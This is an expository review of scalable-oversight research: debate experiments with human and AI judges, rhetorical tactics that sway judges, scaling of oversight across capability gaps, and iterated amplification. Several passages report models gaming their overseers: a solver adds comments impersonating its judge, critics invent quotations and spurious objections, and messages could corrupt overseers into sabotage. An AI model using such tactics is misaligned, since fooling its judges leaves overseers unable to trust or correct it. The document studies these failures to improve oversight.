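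Debate mainly helped people who began with a mistaken view of the general subject, for instance that nobody had ever built a supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44.4%, though more than half of them were still wrong. Among people with the right general view, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2%.

The evidence for debate is weaker if we look only at judges' final accuracy. With 92 judges, debate's 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and its lead of about nine points over consultancy could also be due to chance. The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, which gave it more room to improve. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists check them.

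### Votes and discussions among judges

Carro and colleagues used the same debates to test what groups of judges could add. In their analysis, they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes from before and after the debate. They didn't run a separate voting experiment.

| Method | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
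| Votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both figures in the second row are for weighted votes, so the gain of nearly 20 points comes from the debate, not the weighting. The advantage of weighting is the difference between the rows, which after the debate is 2.8 points, or two groups out of 72.

The advantage of voting was also modest. Individual readers in the experiments that supplied the votes were right about 59% of the time after the debate. By Condorcet's formula, the majority of three such readers with independent errors would be right 63% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate.

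Discussing a debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy in two experiments. In the first, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in an online chat for three to ten minutes, usually in groups of two to four, while a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 52.0% before the debate, 63.0% after it and 62.2% after the discussion. Seven people switched away from the right answer during the discussion, and six switched to it. In the second experiment, 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, not a significant change.

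The more confident of these judges were more often right. Among people who read a debate in the main experiment or before a human discussion, those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for the group as a whole. A developer could use judges' confidence to decide which verdicts to keep, as with Khan and colleagues' judges.

### Rhetoric that works on judges

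In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, also from October 2026, judges' confidence did not predict whether they were right. Each judge, recruited through Prolific, read one AI-written debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. The judges had not read the story and, unlike those in the other story experiments, had no verified quotations. They received $4.50 for about 15 minutes' work, plus 50 cents if they chose the real culprit. Liu and colleagues analyzed the answers of 369 people after excluding 31 who had read implausibly fast or couldn't recall what the story was about.

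For each of four stories, the researchers first had AI systems write an ordinary debate of six turns, three for each side. Then they had one side's later turns rewritten to include a rhetorical tactic. There were four tactics:

- anchoring, in which the debater keeps returning to the facts that it presented first
- verbosity, in which it adds words and an extra supporting reason
- jargon, in which it uses legal or forensic language
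- fallacies, in which it relies on faulty reasoning such as a false choice between two options

The other side's turns stayed the same. The side using the tactic sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent person, so the experiment could separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right.

| Debate | Judges | Chose the first speaker's suspect |
|---|---|---|
| No tactic | 72 | 70.8% |
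| First speaker used a tactic | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker used a tactic | 149 | 49.7% |

The first speaker's win rate was 17.2 percentage points higher when they used a tactic than when their opponent did. Half of this difference, 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), is the average shift towards the side using the tactic. Estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant by itself.

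First speakers did no better with a tactic than in the ordinary debates (first row of the table), so the whole effect seems to come from second speakers. This may be due to chance, since there were only 72 people in the ordinary debates.

Liu and colleagues also asked judges how much experience they had of judging debates, taking part in them, solving mysteries and spotting the tactic in question. None of this experience was associated with higher accuracy or consistently protected judges against the rhetoric. Judges who knew the tactic well followed it just as often as those who didn't. The 86 judges who felt most familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who felt least familiar, but with so many comparisons, one difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

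The most confident judges did badly too. Of the 107 who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale, fewer than half chose the real culprit. More confident judges were also slightly more likely to side with the debater who used a tactic.

Few judges could tell when a debater was using a tactic. They reported biased argument in 55% of the debates with a tactic and 49% of those without one. Only 30% correctly named the side that had used one. These judges agreed with that side less often, 48% of the time compared with 63% for everyone else, but they were no better at finding the culprit. That makes sense, because the tactic came from the honest side about as often as from the dishonest one, so resisting it helps a judge only if they then turn to the evidence.

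Some judges apparently did this. In a story about a stolen necklace, 34 judges explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence, such as heel marks in the carpet, and 29 of them were right. Of the 16 who gave other reasons, four were right, and several were distracted by a colonel with large pockets. In another story, however, judges who relied on physical evidence did no better than the rest. Explanations were optional, so these comparisons leave out about a third of the judges.

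These results don't establish that expertise is useless. Expertise was self-reported, and Hartmann's crowdworkers who claimed skill in English had shown that such reports can mean little. The subgroups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage. The debates also gave skilled judges little chance to show their skill. Only about 52% of all verdicts were right, including 37 of 72 in the ordinary debates, which used no tactics. If the transcripts contain too little information to settle who did it, even skilled judges have to guess.

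The size of the effect is also uncertain. The researchers tested each rewritten debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side with the tactic and none moved away. Unselected rhetoric might have less effect. But these debaters had no training in persuading people, and a system that learned from thousands of human verdicts might find much more effective tactics.

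Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not have caused this difference, because the order was fixed within each story. The honest side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and those two mysteries could simply have been harder.

### When AI is the better persuader

Michael and colleagues used student debaters as a stand-in for future AI systems, because in 2023 the students argued better than GPT-4. That ranking no longer holds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The persuaders included world championship debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. AI was more persuasive than these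 experts, even when they chose their subjects, did research in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000. It was also more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising company at raising real donations for charity.

The judges in the 2023 experiment therefore never faced the kind of opponent that debate is meant to control. Students fooled them in 40% of dishonest consultancies. A current AI system would probably fool them more often, which would lower the 74% accuracy with consultancy. The effect on the 84% accuracy with debate is harder to predict, because both sides would be stronger and the honest one would also be better at finding evidence and exposing lies. A weak honest debater contributed to nearly half of the wrong verdicts, so a stronger one might prevent some of those errors.

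Debate rules may also remove much of AI's advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues traced that advantage largely to how much information AI can produce quickly. After coaching, the human experts matched an AI that had to write at human speed and in messages of human length. All the debate experiments with hidden stories tightly limited length. A limit of 150 words per turn may therefore protect judges as well as save them time, though no experiment has compared short and long debates between today's most persuasive systems.

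### How much the judges' skill explains

Judges have been much more accurate in some of these experiments than in others, and it is tempting to credit their skill.

| Experiment | Judges' preparation | What they could rely on | Accuracy after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Selected, then five weeks' practice | Verified quotations | 88% |
| Michael and colleagues | Mostly competitive debaters, with regular feedback | Verified quotations | 84% |
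| Rahman and colleagues | Selected for their beliefs | Cited sources | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | None | The debaters' claims | 58% |
| Liu and colleagues | One practice debate | The debaters' claims | 52% |

The judges with the most preparation also had the best evidence, so the table can't show whether preparation or evidence mattered more. The questions also differed. Khan and colleagues' selected judges might have done no better than anyone else on the detective stories, and untrained crowdworkers might have scored 80% if they had been given verified quotations.

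The firmest evidence about skill comes from comparing judges within a single experiment. Michael and colleagues' judges differed somewhat in accuracy although nearly all were experienced, and in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the experience that judges claimed did not improve their performance. These findings are compatible, because judging skill may be real but hard for people to recognise in themselves. If so, a developer would have to test for it.

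No experiment has yet measured human judges' ability and then had them judge the same debates. No one has randomly assigned only some judges to receive training, or compared domain experts with outsiders as judges of debates in the experts' field. So Irving and Askell's conjecture that debate helps judges above some threshold and harms those below it has not been tested on people.

Researchers could test this directly with existing methods. They could measure the judging skill of a few hundred bookkeepers and doctors on questions outside medicine, then have all of them answer questions like the one about simvastatin, some with a debate and some without. If debate worked as its supporters hope, it would make the better bookkeepers nearly as accurate as the doctors. The results for the weakest bookkeepers would be just as useful, because they would show whether a developer can keep such judges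 on the panel or has to screen them out.

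## Experiments that vary the judge's ability by using AI judges

Measuring the judging skill of several hundred people and then having them all judge debates is slow and expensive. A researcher who uses AI judges can get a weaker one by choosing a smaller language model, or by switching off a model's reasoning, and can show the same debates to the weaker and stronger judges. AI judges also work fast. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 verdicts from people and more than 75,000 from models.

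Experiments that train a model on a judge's verdicts need even more verdicts. In Wang's study of judge hacking, each training step used 64 verdicts and a run lasted at least 150 steps, so it needed at least 9,600 verdicts. A person who spent a minute on each would need at least 160 hours for one run, and the study had 42 runs.

### Judges who lack ability instead of a text

In the experiments where human judges did best, they lacked only access to a story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) wanted to test judges who were also worse at reasoning or knew less than the debaters. They drew 128 two-option questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included maths, logic, science and questions about images, the judge could see everything the debaters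 saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, acted as the debaters and consultants, and four models acted as judges.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. The same judge answering alone is a harder baseline, and the table compares debate with it on the eight tasks without images.

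| Judge | Debate, when an article was hidden | Debate, when nothing was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better than answering alone | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

The right-hand column loosely fits Irving and Askell's conjecture that debate harms judges below some threshold of ability. It also suggests an upper limit beyond which debate helps little, since a judge as capable as the debaters has little to learn from them. But four models are too few to locate a threshold. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that the models' training had prepared them to answer questions rather than judge debates.

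Researchers read 12 debates from the logic task that the strongest judge had got wrong. In 11, the judge had made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Even when a debater points out a flaw, the judge still has to follow the reasoning.

In a variant closer to real training, the adviser chose which answer to defend. Judges who heard only a consultant mostly accepted its choice, right or wrong. When a second debater argued for the other answer, judges rejected wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected more of the right ones.

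### When a critic helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions that predict whether debate will help. One model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, accepts or disputes the solution and gives its reasons. The two may then argue further, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. This is a fairer comparison than the usual form of consultancy, in which a model may have to defend an answer it would otherwise reject.

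The researchers scored judges from 0 to 100 by averaging two F1 scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising wrong ones, so a judge that accepts every solution scores badly.

| Task | Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
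| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 |

The judge's ability to solve the problems did not predict how much debate helped. Gemini 3 Flash could solve about one puzzle in eight but gained a lot from debate, while gpt-oss-20B could solve most of its problems and gained almost nothing. Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings without a significant gain, the critic was not clearly better than the judge.

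The judges in those two pairings also checked less often when a critic took part. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the solution itself. gpt-oss-20B had done so in 82% of them when only the proposer argued, but in only 31% when there was also a critic. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 67% to 53%. The three judges that benefited checked at least 91% of the time in debates. A bookkeeper who hears the objection that spacing the doses doesn't help can likewise look up the enzyme or just repeat the objection. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show whether one of them would have been enough.

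Where debate helped, it mainly led judges to accept fewer wrong solutions. They accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than with consultancy, and rejected right ones about as often. This is useful in training, where accepting wrong answers seems to do more harm than rejecting right ones. Opus 4.5, however, tended to reject right solutions when it saw them without any argument, and adding a critique made it accept 33 percentage points more of them.

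Elasky and colleagues also kept one set of programming debates fixed and changed only the judge.

| Judge | Score with consultancy | Score with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 80.5 | 83.7 |

The larger judge was 11 points better when only the proposer argued, but hardly better in a debate. On these problems, a good critic made up for nearly all of the difference in the judges' ability. Some of the smaller judge's weakness came from its instructions, which told it to be sceptical of the proposer. With simpler instructions, its consultancy score rose to 77.4 and the gain from debate was only 7.3 points. All of the benefit of debate came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds changed almost nothing.

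### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how well an overseer would do against a system far more capable than itself. They measured the expertise gap in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. If two players have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

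In the Elo rating system, a player who leads by 400 points should win ten games in eleven. Engels and colleagues measured the models' general ability by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They then had the models play four oversight games, including debate, and rated each model separately as an overseer and as an opponent.

In debate, judges' ratings rose with their general ability on three of four sets of questions, while debaters' ratings stayed roughly flat. Greater ability therefore helped judges more than it helped debaters. However, these debaters were following instructions and had not been trained to persuade the judge.

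Under the formula, a judge rated 200 points above the debaters in the game would be right 76% of the time, one rated 100 points above them 64%, and one with the same rating 50%. When the debaters' general rating is 400 points above the judge's, Engels and colleagues estimate that the judge would be right 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The 51.7% estimate already allows for a chain of overseers, in which each model checks a slightly more capable one, if a chain would do better than a single judge. Every link has to succeed, so a chain of two would need each link to succeed about 72% of the time to reach that figure. The other games had success rates of 9% to 14% at the same gap, but comparing them with debate makes debate look much safer than it is, because a random player almost never wins those games. The tested models' ratings spanned only 274 points, so every figure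 for a 400-point gap assumes that the trend continues beyond the data.

### Whether the judge's ability or the gap matters more

The gap in ability between a judge and the AI system it judges can be large because the judge is poor or because the system has improved. If the system's chance of fooling the judge depends on this gap, overseers must become more skilled with every new model. But if it depends on the judge's own ability, a good enough overseer may remain good enough for some time.

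Wang tried to separate these by training two small models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on school maths problems. The reward was a judge model's confidence that the solution was correct, and the judge had no answer key. Wang used eight judges, in 12 combinations of judge and trained model. Before training, Wang measured each judge's ability as the chance that it would score a random right solution above a random wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge.

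Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the model in training, so the gap between them usually favored the judge. In one planned comparison, a 3-billion-parameter judge had a large lead over the smaller trained model, and a 7-billion-parameter judge had a smaller lead over the larger one. Wang counted a judge as fooled once its acceptance rate for wrong answers had risen halfway from its starting level to 100%. Training fooled the 3-billion judge after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7-billion judge. If the lead were what mattered, the 3-billion judge should have taken at least as long to fool. In a second planned pair, the less able judge was also fooled first despite its larger lead.

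The judges' ability also largely matched how badly they failed in the end. The table shows five judges that supervised the smaller model.

| Judge | Ability before training | Wrong answers accepted, before and late in training | Trained model's accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 33% → 21% |
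| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |

Across all 12 combinations, the correlation between a judge's initial ability and how badly training fooled it was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation with the gap was −0.30, and its interval included zero. The judge's ability therefore seems to matter more than the gap, at least for how far the hacking goes, though Wang cautions that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Only one judge was smaller than the model it supervised, and it could solve the problems about as well as that model, so the study hardly covers overseers less capable than the system they supervise.

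Even with the best judge, training mostly avoided harming the model but improved it little. No combination raised average accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points at any stage. When Wang used the answer key as the reward, the larger model gained 5.4 points. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with the answer key, so its judges can't be the only reason it improved so little.

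### Training with a critic present

Kenton and colleagues asked in 2026 whether debate could protect a judge during training. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems. The judge was the weaker Flash Lite, which could solve about 66% of the problems. The trained model solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge.

In the comparison condition, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. In debate training, a second copy of the model first wrote a short critique. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Rewards from both roles trained the same model, and the judge never changed.

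Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone and 74.7% with debate. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points). Debate's larger benefit was that accuracy held steady as training continued, whereas with the judge alone it fell from its peak. Developers who have no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and stop there, so they would gain more from debate than the two-point difference between the peaks.

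Without a critic, the solver learned to add comments impersonating the judge to its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Kenton and colleagues also had the judge compare two solutions, as annotators do in RLHF. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed a single solution, because the judge often chose between solutions for reasons other than correctness. So side-by-side comparison, which helped crowdworkers see that GPT-2's stories were worse, may offer no protection once a model trains against the judge.

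To test a less able judge, the researchers switched off Flash Lite's reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words. This judge was fooled faster during training. A critique slowed the decline, and a reply from the solver slowed it further. With both, accuracy was nearly the same as with the normal judge and a critique alone. The normal judge gained nothing from the reply. Weakening the judge both lowered its ability and widened the gap, so this experiment can't settle Wang's question.

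The debates were not always honest. Critics facing the weakened judge invented quotations and used capital letters for emphasis, and solvers answered in the same style. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers capped critiques at 50 to 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in similar ways. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

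A further test shows how a judge can limit even an honest critic. The critic learned to identify wrong solutions when the researchers rewarded it for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. Irving and Askell had worried about judges who don't listen to corrections, a problem that better debaters do not solve.

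### How far the results apply to people

Carro and colleagues also had models judge debates on the subjects where debate had improved people's accuracy. In a second version, they told half of the model judges to hold a false general belief, like those some people held, and half to hold the true one. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Judge | Accuracy before and after debate | The same, with assigned beliefs |
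|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% → 57.6%* | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% → 47.5%* | Not shown |

This evidence that people are better judges is weaker than it first appears. Without assigned beliefs, the larger models already answered most questions correctly before the debate, so debate could correct few mistakes but could change many right answers to wrong ones. People started below 50% and had much more room to improve. Even after debate, they were less accurate than every model in the table except Gemma. Assigned beliefs gave the models a starting point closer to people's, and two of the five then improved significantly, though by less than people did.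 But a model that sticks to an assigned belief may be following its instructions rather than failing to recognize a good argument.

Gemma's result is harder to dismiss because it began with a fair amount of knowledge and debate reduced its accuracy to roughly the level of guessing. Its predecessor was also the weakest judge in the 2024 experiments and did worse with debate than alone when nothing was hidden. Very weak model judges may therefore be a real risk. A person with little knowledge wouldn't necessarily fail in the same way, since people in this experiment knew less than Gemma at the start and still improved. A bookkeeper who knows no pharmacology can still be excellent at spotting a contradiction, but models that know less also tend to reason and read worse. Replacing the bookkeeper with a small model therefore lowers both knowledge and judging skill.

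Groups of model judges also responded differently to discussion, which had made no clear difference for groups of people. The accuracy of seven different models rose from 58.3% to 64.3% after they discussed a debate. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve, and copies in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. A developer who wants an AI panel to stand in for a human jury would at least need to use different models.

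Some findings depend on details with no close human equivalent. Simpler instructions raised one judge's scores and lowered another's, and a person is unlikely to mistake a solver's text for their own. The judges also often came from the same model family as the debaters, so they may have shared blind spots that people lack. Other findings should apply more widely because they concern what the judge has to work with. A critic who knows no more than the overseer has little to add, and an overseer who doesn't check objections can't tell good ones from bad. The experiment with detective stories suggested that long-windedness is a risk with human judges too.

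Kenton and colleagues point out that one generation of models may well supervise the training of the next. Experiments with AI judges would then directly test the arrangement used in practice, and human overseers would need enough skill to tell whether the judge model was still working properly.

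## Splitting hard questions so that less skilled people can judge them

A person who can't follow a whole argument may still be able to follow each step. Amplification relies on this. Someone with a hard question asks AI assistants a series of easier ones and combines their replies, and a model then learns to give the combined answer directly. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks too large for one person to do or judge, such as comparing two designs for a city's transit system.

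### A textbook problem in 15-minute pieces

Suppose a pharmacology textbook has a problem about an imaginary antibiotic that blocks an enzyme. A patient takes a dose at 8 a.m. Does the drug still block the enzyme at 10 p.m.? Nobody working on the problem has studied pharmacology, and each person has 15 minutes with the book.

Anna doesn't know what the blocking depends on, so she asks. Ben finds the right page and replies that the drug works as long as the blood contains more than 0.25 mg of it per litre. Anna then asks how much the blood will contain 14 hours after the dose. Carla gets this question and splits it again. One person tells her the level starts at 2 mg per litre, and another that it halves every five hours. Carla works out that it will be 1 mg after five hours, 0.5 after ten and 0.25 after 15, so at 14 hours it must still be slightly above 0.25. Anna concludes that the enzyme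 is still blocked.

Five people have spent up to 75 minutes on a problem that a pharmacology student might solve in five minutes. Only Anna had to know what the problem was, but she had to think of the right questions.

In amplification, an AI model does the work of everyone except Anna. Christiano and colleagues describe four processes that run at the same time:

- A person answers sample questions with the model's help, and the developers record every subquestion and answer.
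- A second model learns from these records to imitate the person's choices.
- The imitator and copies of the first model answer many more questions together.
- The first model learns to predict those answers without splitting the questions.

At first the model's replies are useless, so it can learn only from questions the person answers unaided. Once it can answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which it then learns to answer too. The splitting doesn't have to be efficient, because the model can still learn even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one.

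Christiano calls the ideal version of this process HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can put questions to copies of themselves, who can question further copies, and so on without end. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* adds that time stands still for each copy while it waits for replies. If each person asks ten questions, a tree with three layers below the top contains 1,111 people, who do about 278 hours of work if each works for 15 minutes. A trained model can only approximate HCH. In theory, HCH could play perfect chess by exploring every possible game, but no model could learn to do that much work in a moment.

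Amplification depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that people can keep splitting any hard question into easier ones whose answers settle it, until they reach questions that a smart person can answer in 15 minutes. According to the guide, a good split might exist that the person can't find. Debate avoids this problem by letting the debaters choose which subquestion to check.

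Someone also has to combine the answers, which can involve values as well as facts. Christiano and colleagues split the transit question into usefulness, cost and risk, then split each of those further. One of the smallest pieces is how to weigh costs now against costs much later, which research into bus routes can't settle.

Large trees need careful people as well. Suppose each person asks three questions, the tree has four layers below the top, and the final answer is right only if all 121 people are right. If each person is right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, the final answer is right only 30% of the time. With three people on every question and a majority vote, it is right 96% of the time. As with other votes, this corrects only random lapses.

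### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders (2018) noticed that discussions of amplification involved two very different kinds of overseer. One kind, the high-bandwidth overseer, gets between 15 minutes and a day, reads as much of the task as time allows, and can take on any request in ordinary language. They mainly need to try to be helpful. Anna and her colleagues are high-bandwidth overseers.

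Everything a low-bandwidth overseer sees, including the original question and the replies to subquestions, comes from a small fixed set of inputs. The overseer can pass longer material to other copies without looking at it. Because the set is finite, somebody could in principle record the overseer's response to every possible input in a lookup table and use the table instead of the person. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a large collection of these tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could.

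Christiano limits the overseer so severely for security reasons. *Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a series of messages that makes an overseer stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the work. Showing the same argument to ten copies of the person would produce ten saboteurs, and Saunders adds that one corrupted copy could pass the attack on to others. This is an extreme form of systematic error, since a vote among the copies would not help.

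Christiano hopes that any successful attack has to be fairly complex. If every overseer sees only pieces simpler than the simplest attack, nobody in the group can fall for one, and the group is harder to corrupt than its members. Christiano's tentative measure of a question's complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

where µ(Q) is the probability of arriving at question Q by a random process, one of whose methods is to pick some larger question and then one of its subquestions. A subquestion that could belong to many larger questions is therefore more probable, and so simpler. "How long does this drug last?" is a good example. If each question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion is sure to be simpler than its parent when nobody who saw it could guess the parent with more than a 1 in 32 chance. Christiano expects that somebody will find a better definition.

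Christiano felt fairly safe with a set of 10⁸ inputs, fairly unsafe with 10³⁰, and unsure about sizes in between. Saunders estimated how much an overseer could see in each case.

| Type of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a list of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
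| Grey pixels in 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The second row is easy to check, because a list of 10,000 words yields 10,000 × 10,000 = 10⁸ two-word pairs. Inputs in typical English can be longer than two words, because most combinations of words never occur. Even so, an overseer limited to 10⁸ possible inputs could hardly read one full sentence about simvastatin, let alone compare two answers.

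The lower figure, 10⁸, comes from an estimate of how many questions people could test. Someone who invents a question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people produce two million. Christiano guesses that if they looked for dangerous questions, they would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as by random sampling. A year's work would then be equivalent to testing between 20 million and 2 billion random questions, a range that includes 10⁸. Even at the highest rate, the same team would need 5 × 10²⁰ years to match testing 10³⁰ random questions.

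All these numbers are guesses, and Christiano assumed that the overseer was a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who had heard about every known danger. A bookkeeper without that knowledge might be vulnerable to much simpler attacks.

### Expertise moves to the designer

Suppose a bookkeeper has to split the question of whether a patient can take simvastatin and clarithromycin together. An obvious way is to ask whether each drug is safe on its own. For most patients the correct answer to both questions is yes, so the bookkeeper would conclude that the patient can take the drugs together, which is dangerous.

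A pharmacologist would choose different questions: how the body breaks down each drug, whether either drug blocks the other's breakdown, how long the block lasts, and what happens if the other drug's level rises. Bookkeepers with a good reference book could answer these for thousands of pairs of drugs, but they would still depend on the pharmacologist's knowledge of which questions to ask. A doctor who writes a rubric for an AI grader contributes knowledge in a similar way.

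High-bandwidth overseers can fix a poor list of questions, because a sensible person who reads the whole case may notice that nobody has asked about the combination. Low-bandwidth overseers never see the whole case, so the designer has to anticipate the problem.

Saunders argues that the people who split the questions would need to understand AI safety as well as the subject. They might split "What action does the user want me to take?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" This harmless-looking split would lead the system to pursue its own rough model of the user's values as hard as it could, even where the model was wrong. Christiano uses nearly the same example and accepts that good sense alone would not prevent such mistakes. The person splitting the question would have to know which kinds of optimisation take control away from the user,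 and Christiano is counting on further theoretical work to explain this.

Philosophical questions raise the same difficulty. A high-bandwidth system could summarise a decision for a wise person, who might choose well without any theory of how to make decisions. Designers of a low-bandwidth system can't rely on that wisdom, so they would have to write down the theory, or at least a method by which lookup tables could find it. Saunders therefore describes the low-bandwidth version as people working out explicit reasoning that an AI system then learns, rather than as AI learning to reason from people. Reaching this view made Saunders more nervous about the whole approach.

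A commenter on Saunders's post suggested using a high-bandwidth system to design the low-bandwidth one, in case unaided people weren't smart enough to do it. Another worried that a corrupted system could hide an attack in the design and so corrupt the people who checked it. One reply was that a tree of 10¹⁵ overseers might be large enough to produce a good design yet small enough to avoid an attack that would probably appear in a tree of 10²⁰. Nobody in the exchange had evidence for where the danger would begin.

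### Knowledge that people can't put into words

Even an excellent designer can write down only what people know how to explain. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of amplification, gave translation as an example. A fluent translator has learned from a huge number of sentences and applies that knowledge by reading a whole sentence and recognizing how to translate it. Much of this knowledge is useless if the translator sees only fragments, and no one can replace it with written rules because the translator doesn't know the rules.

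Christiano accepted that the system would lose such abilities and proposed to keep splitting tasks anyway. After enough splitting, the system might retain no French and have to look words up in a dictionary. Christiano replied that it could still learn to use outside sources well, including human experts. It would then have to learn when and how far to rely on a translator, but wouldn't need a translator's skill itself. This is a reasonable answer for translation, but it means amplification would still need skilled people, as sources rather than overseers.

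Christiano also offered some evidence that people can explain more than they expect. He had played three rounds of a debate game much like Irving and Askell's photo games, in which a claim that a picture showed a cat because it had pointed ears could narrow to a dispute over a single pixel. He thought the honest player could win quite easily, and that amplification could therefore classify images by following the same steps in reverse. Dai replied that this works only for differences people can describe. Most people can tell two similar-looking acquaintances apart in photographs without being able to explain how.

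Dai's larger concern was that helpfulness might be a skill of this kind. To understand a request, people draw on a lot of unspoken knowledge about what others mean and what they would object to. An overseer who saw only fragments might take requests too literally and never notice. Christiano distinguished AI systems that make such mistakes from those that work against their users. In this view, a system that hacked a bank because it didn't realise the user would object would be incompetent, but might still accept correction. Christiano hoped that simple pieces of reasoning would at least be enough to keep a system from working against its user, and that the system would become more competent as more copies worked together.

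The objection is much weaker for high-bandwidth overseers, because a translator with 15 minutes can read the whole sentence. These overseers could still miss knowledge that depends on reading a whole book or knowing a patient for a long time.

### Ought's experiments with people

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification without people, using a hand-written program to split the questions in five artificial tasks. In one task, a fixed rule moved each of 64 items to a new position, and the model had to predict where an item would be after many moves. The program split the question of where an item would be after 32 moves into where it would be after 16 and where another 16 would take it from there. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of splitting per task, compared with tens of millions of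 correct answers. Christiano and colleagues state that these results don't show whether people can split real problems.

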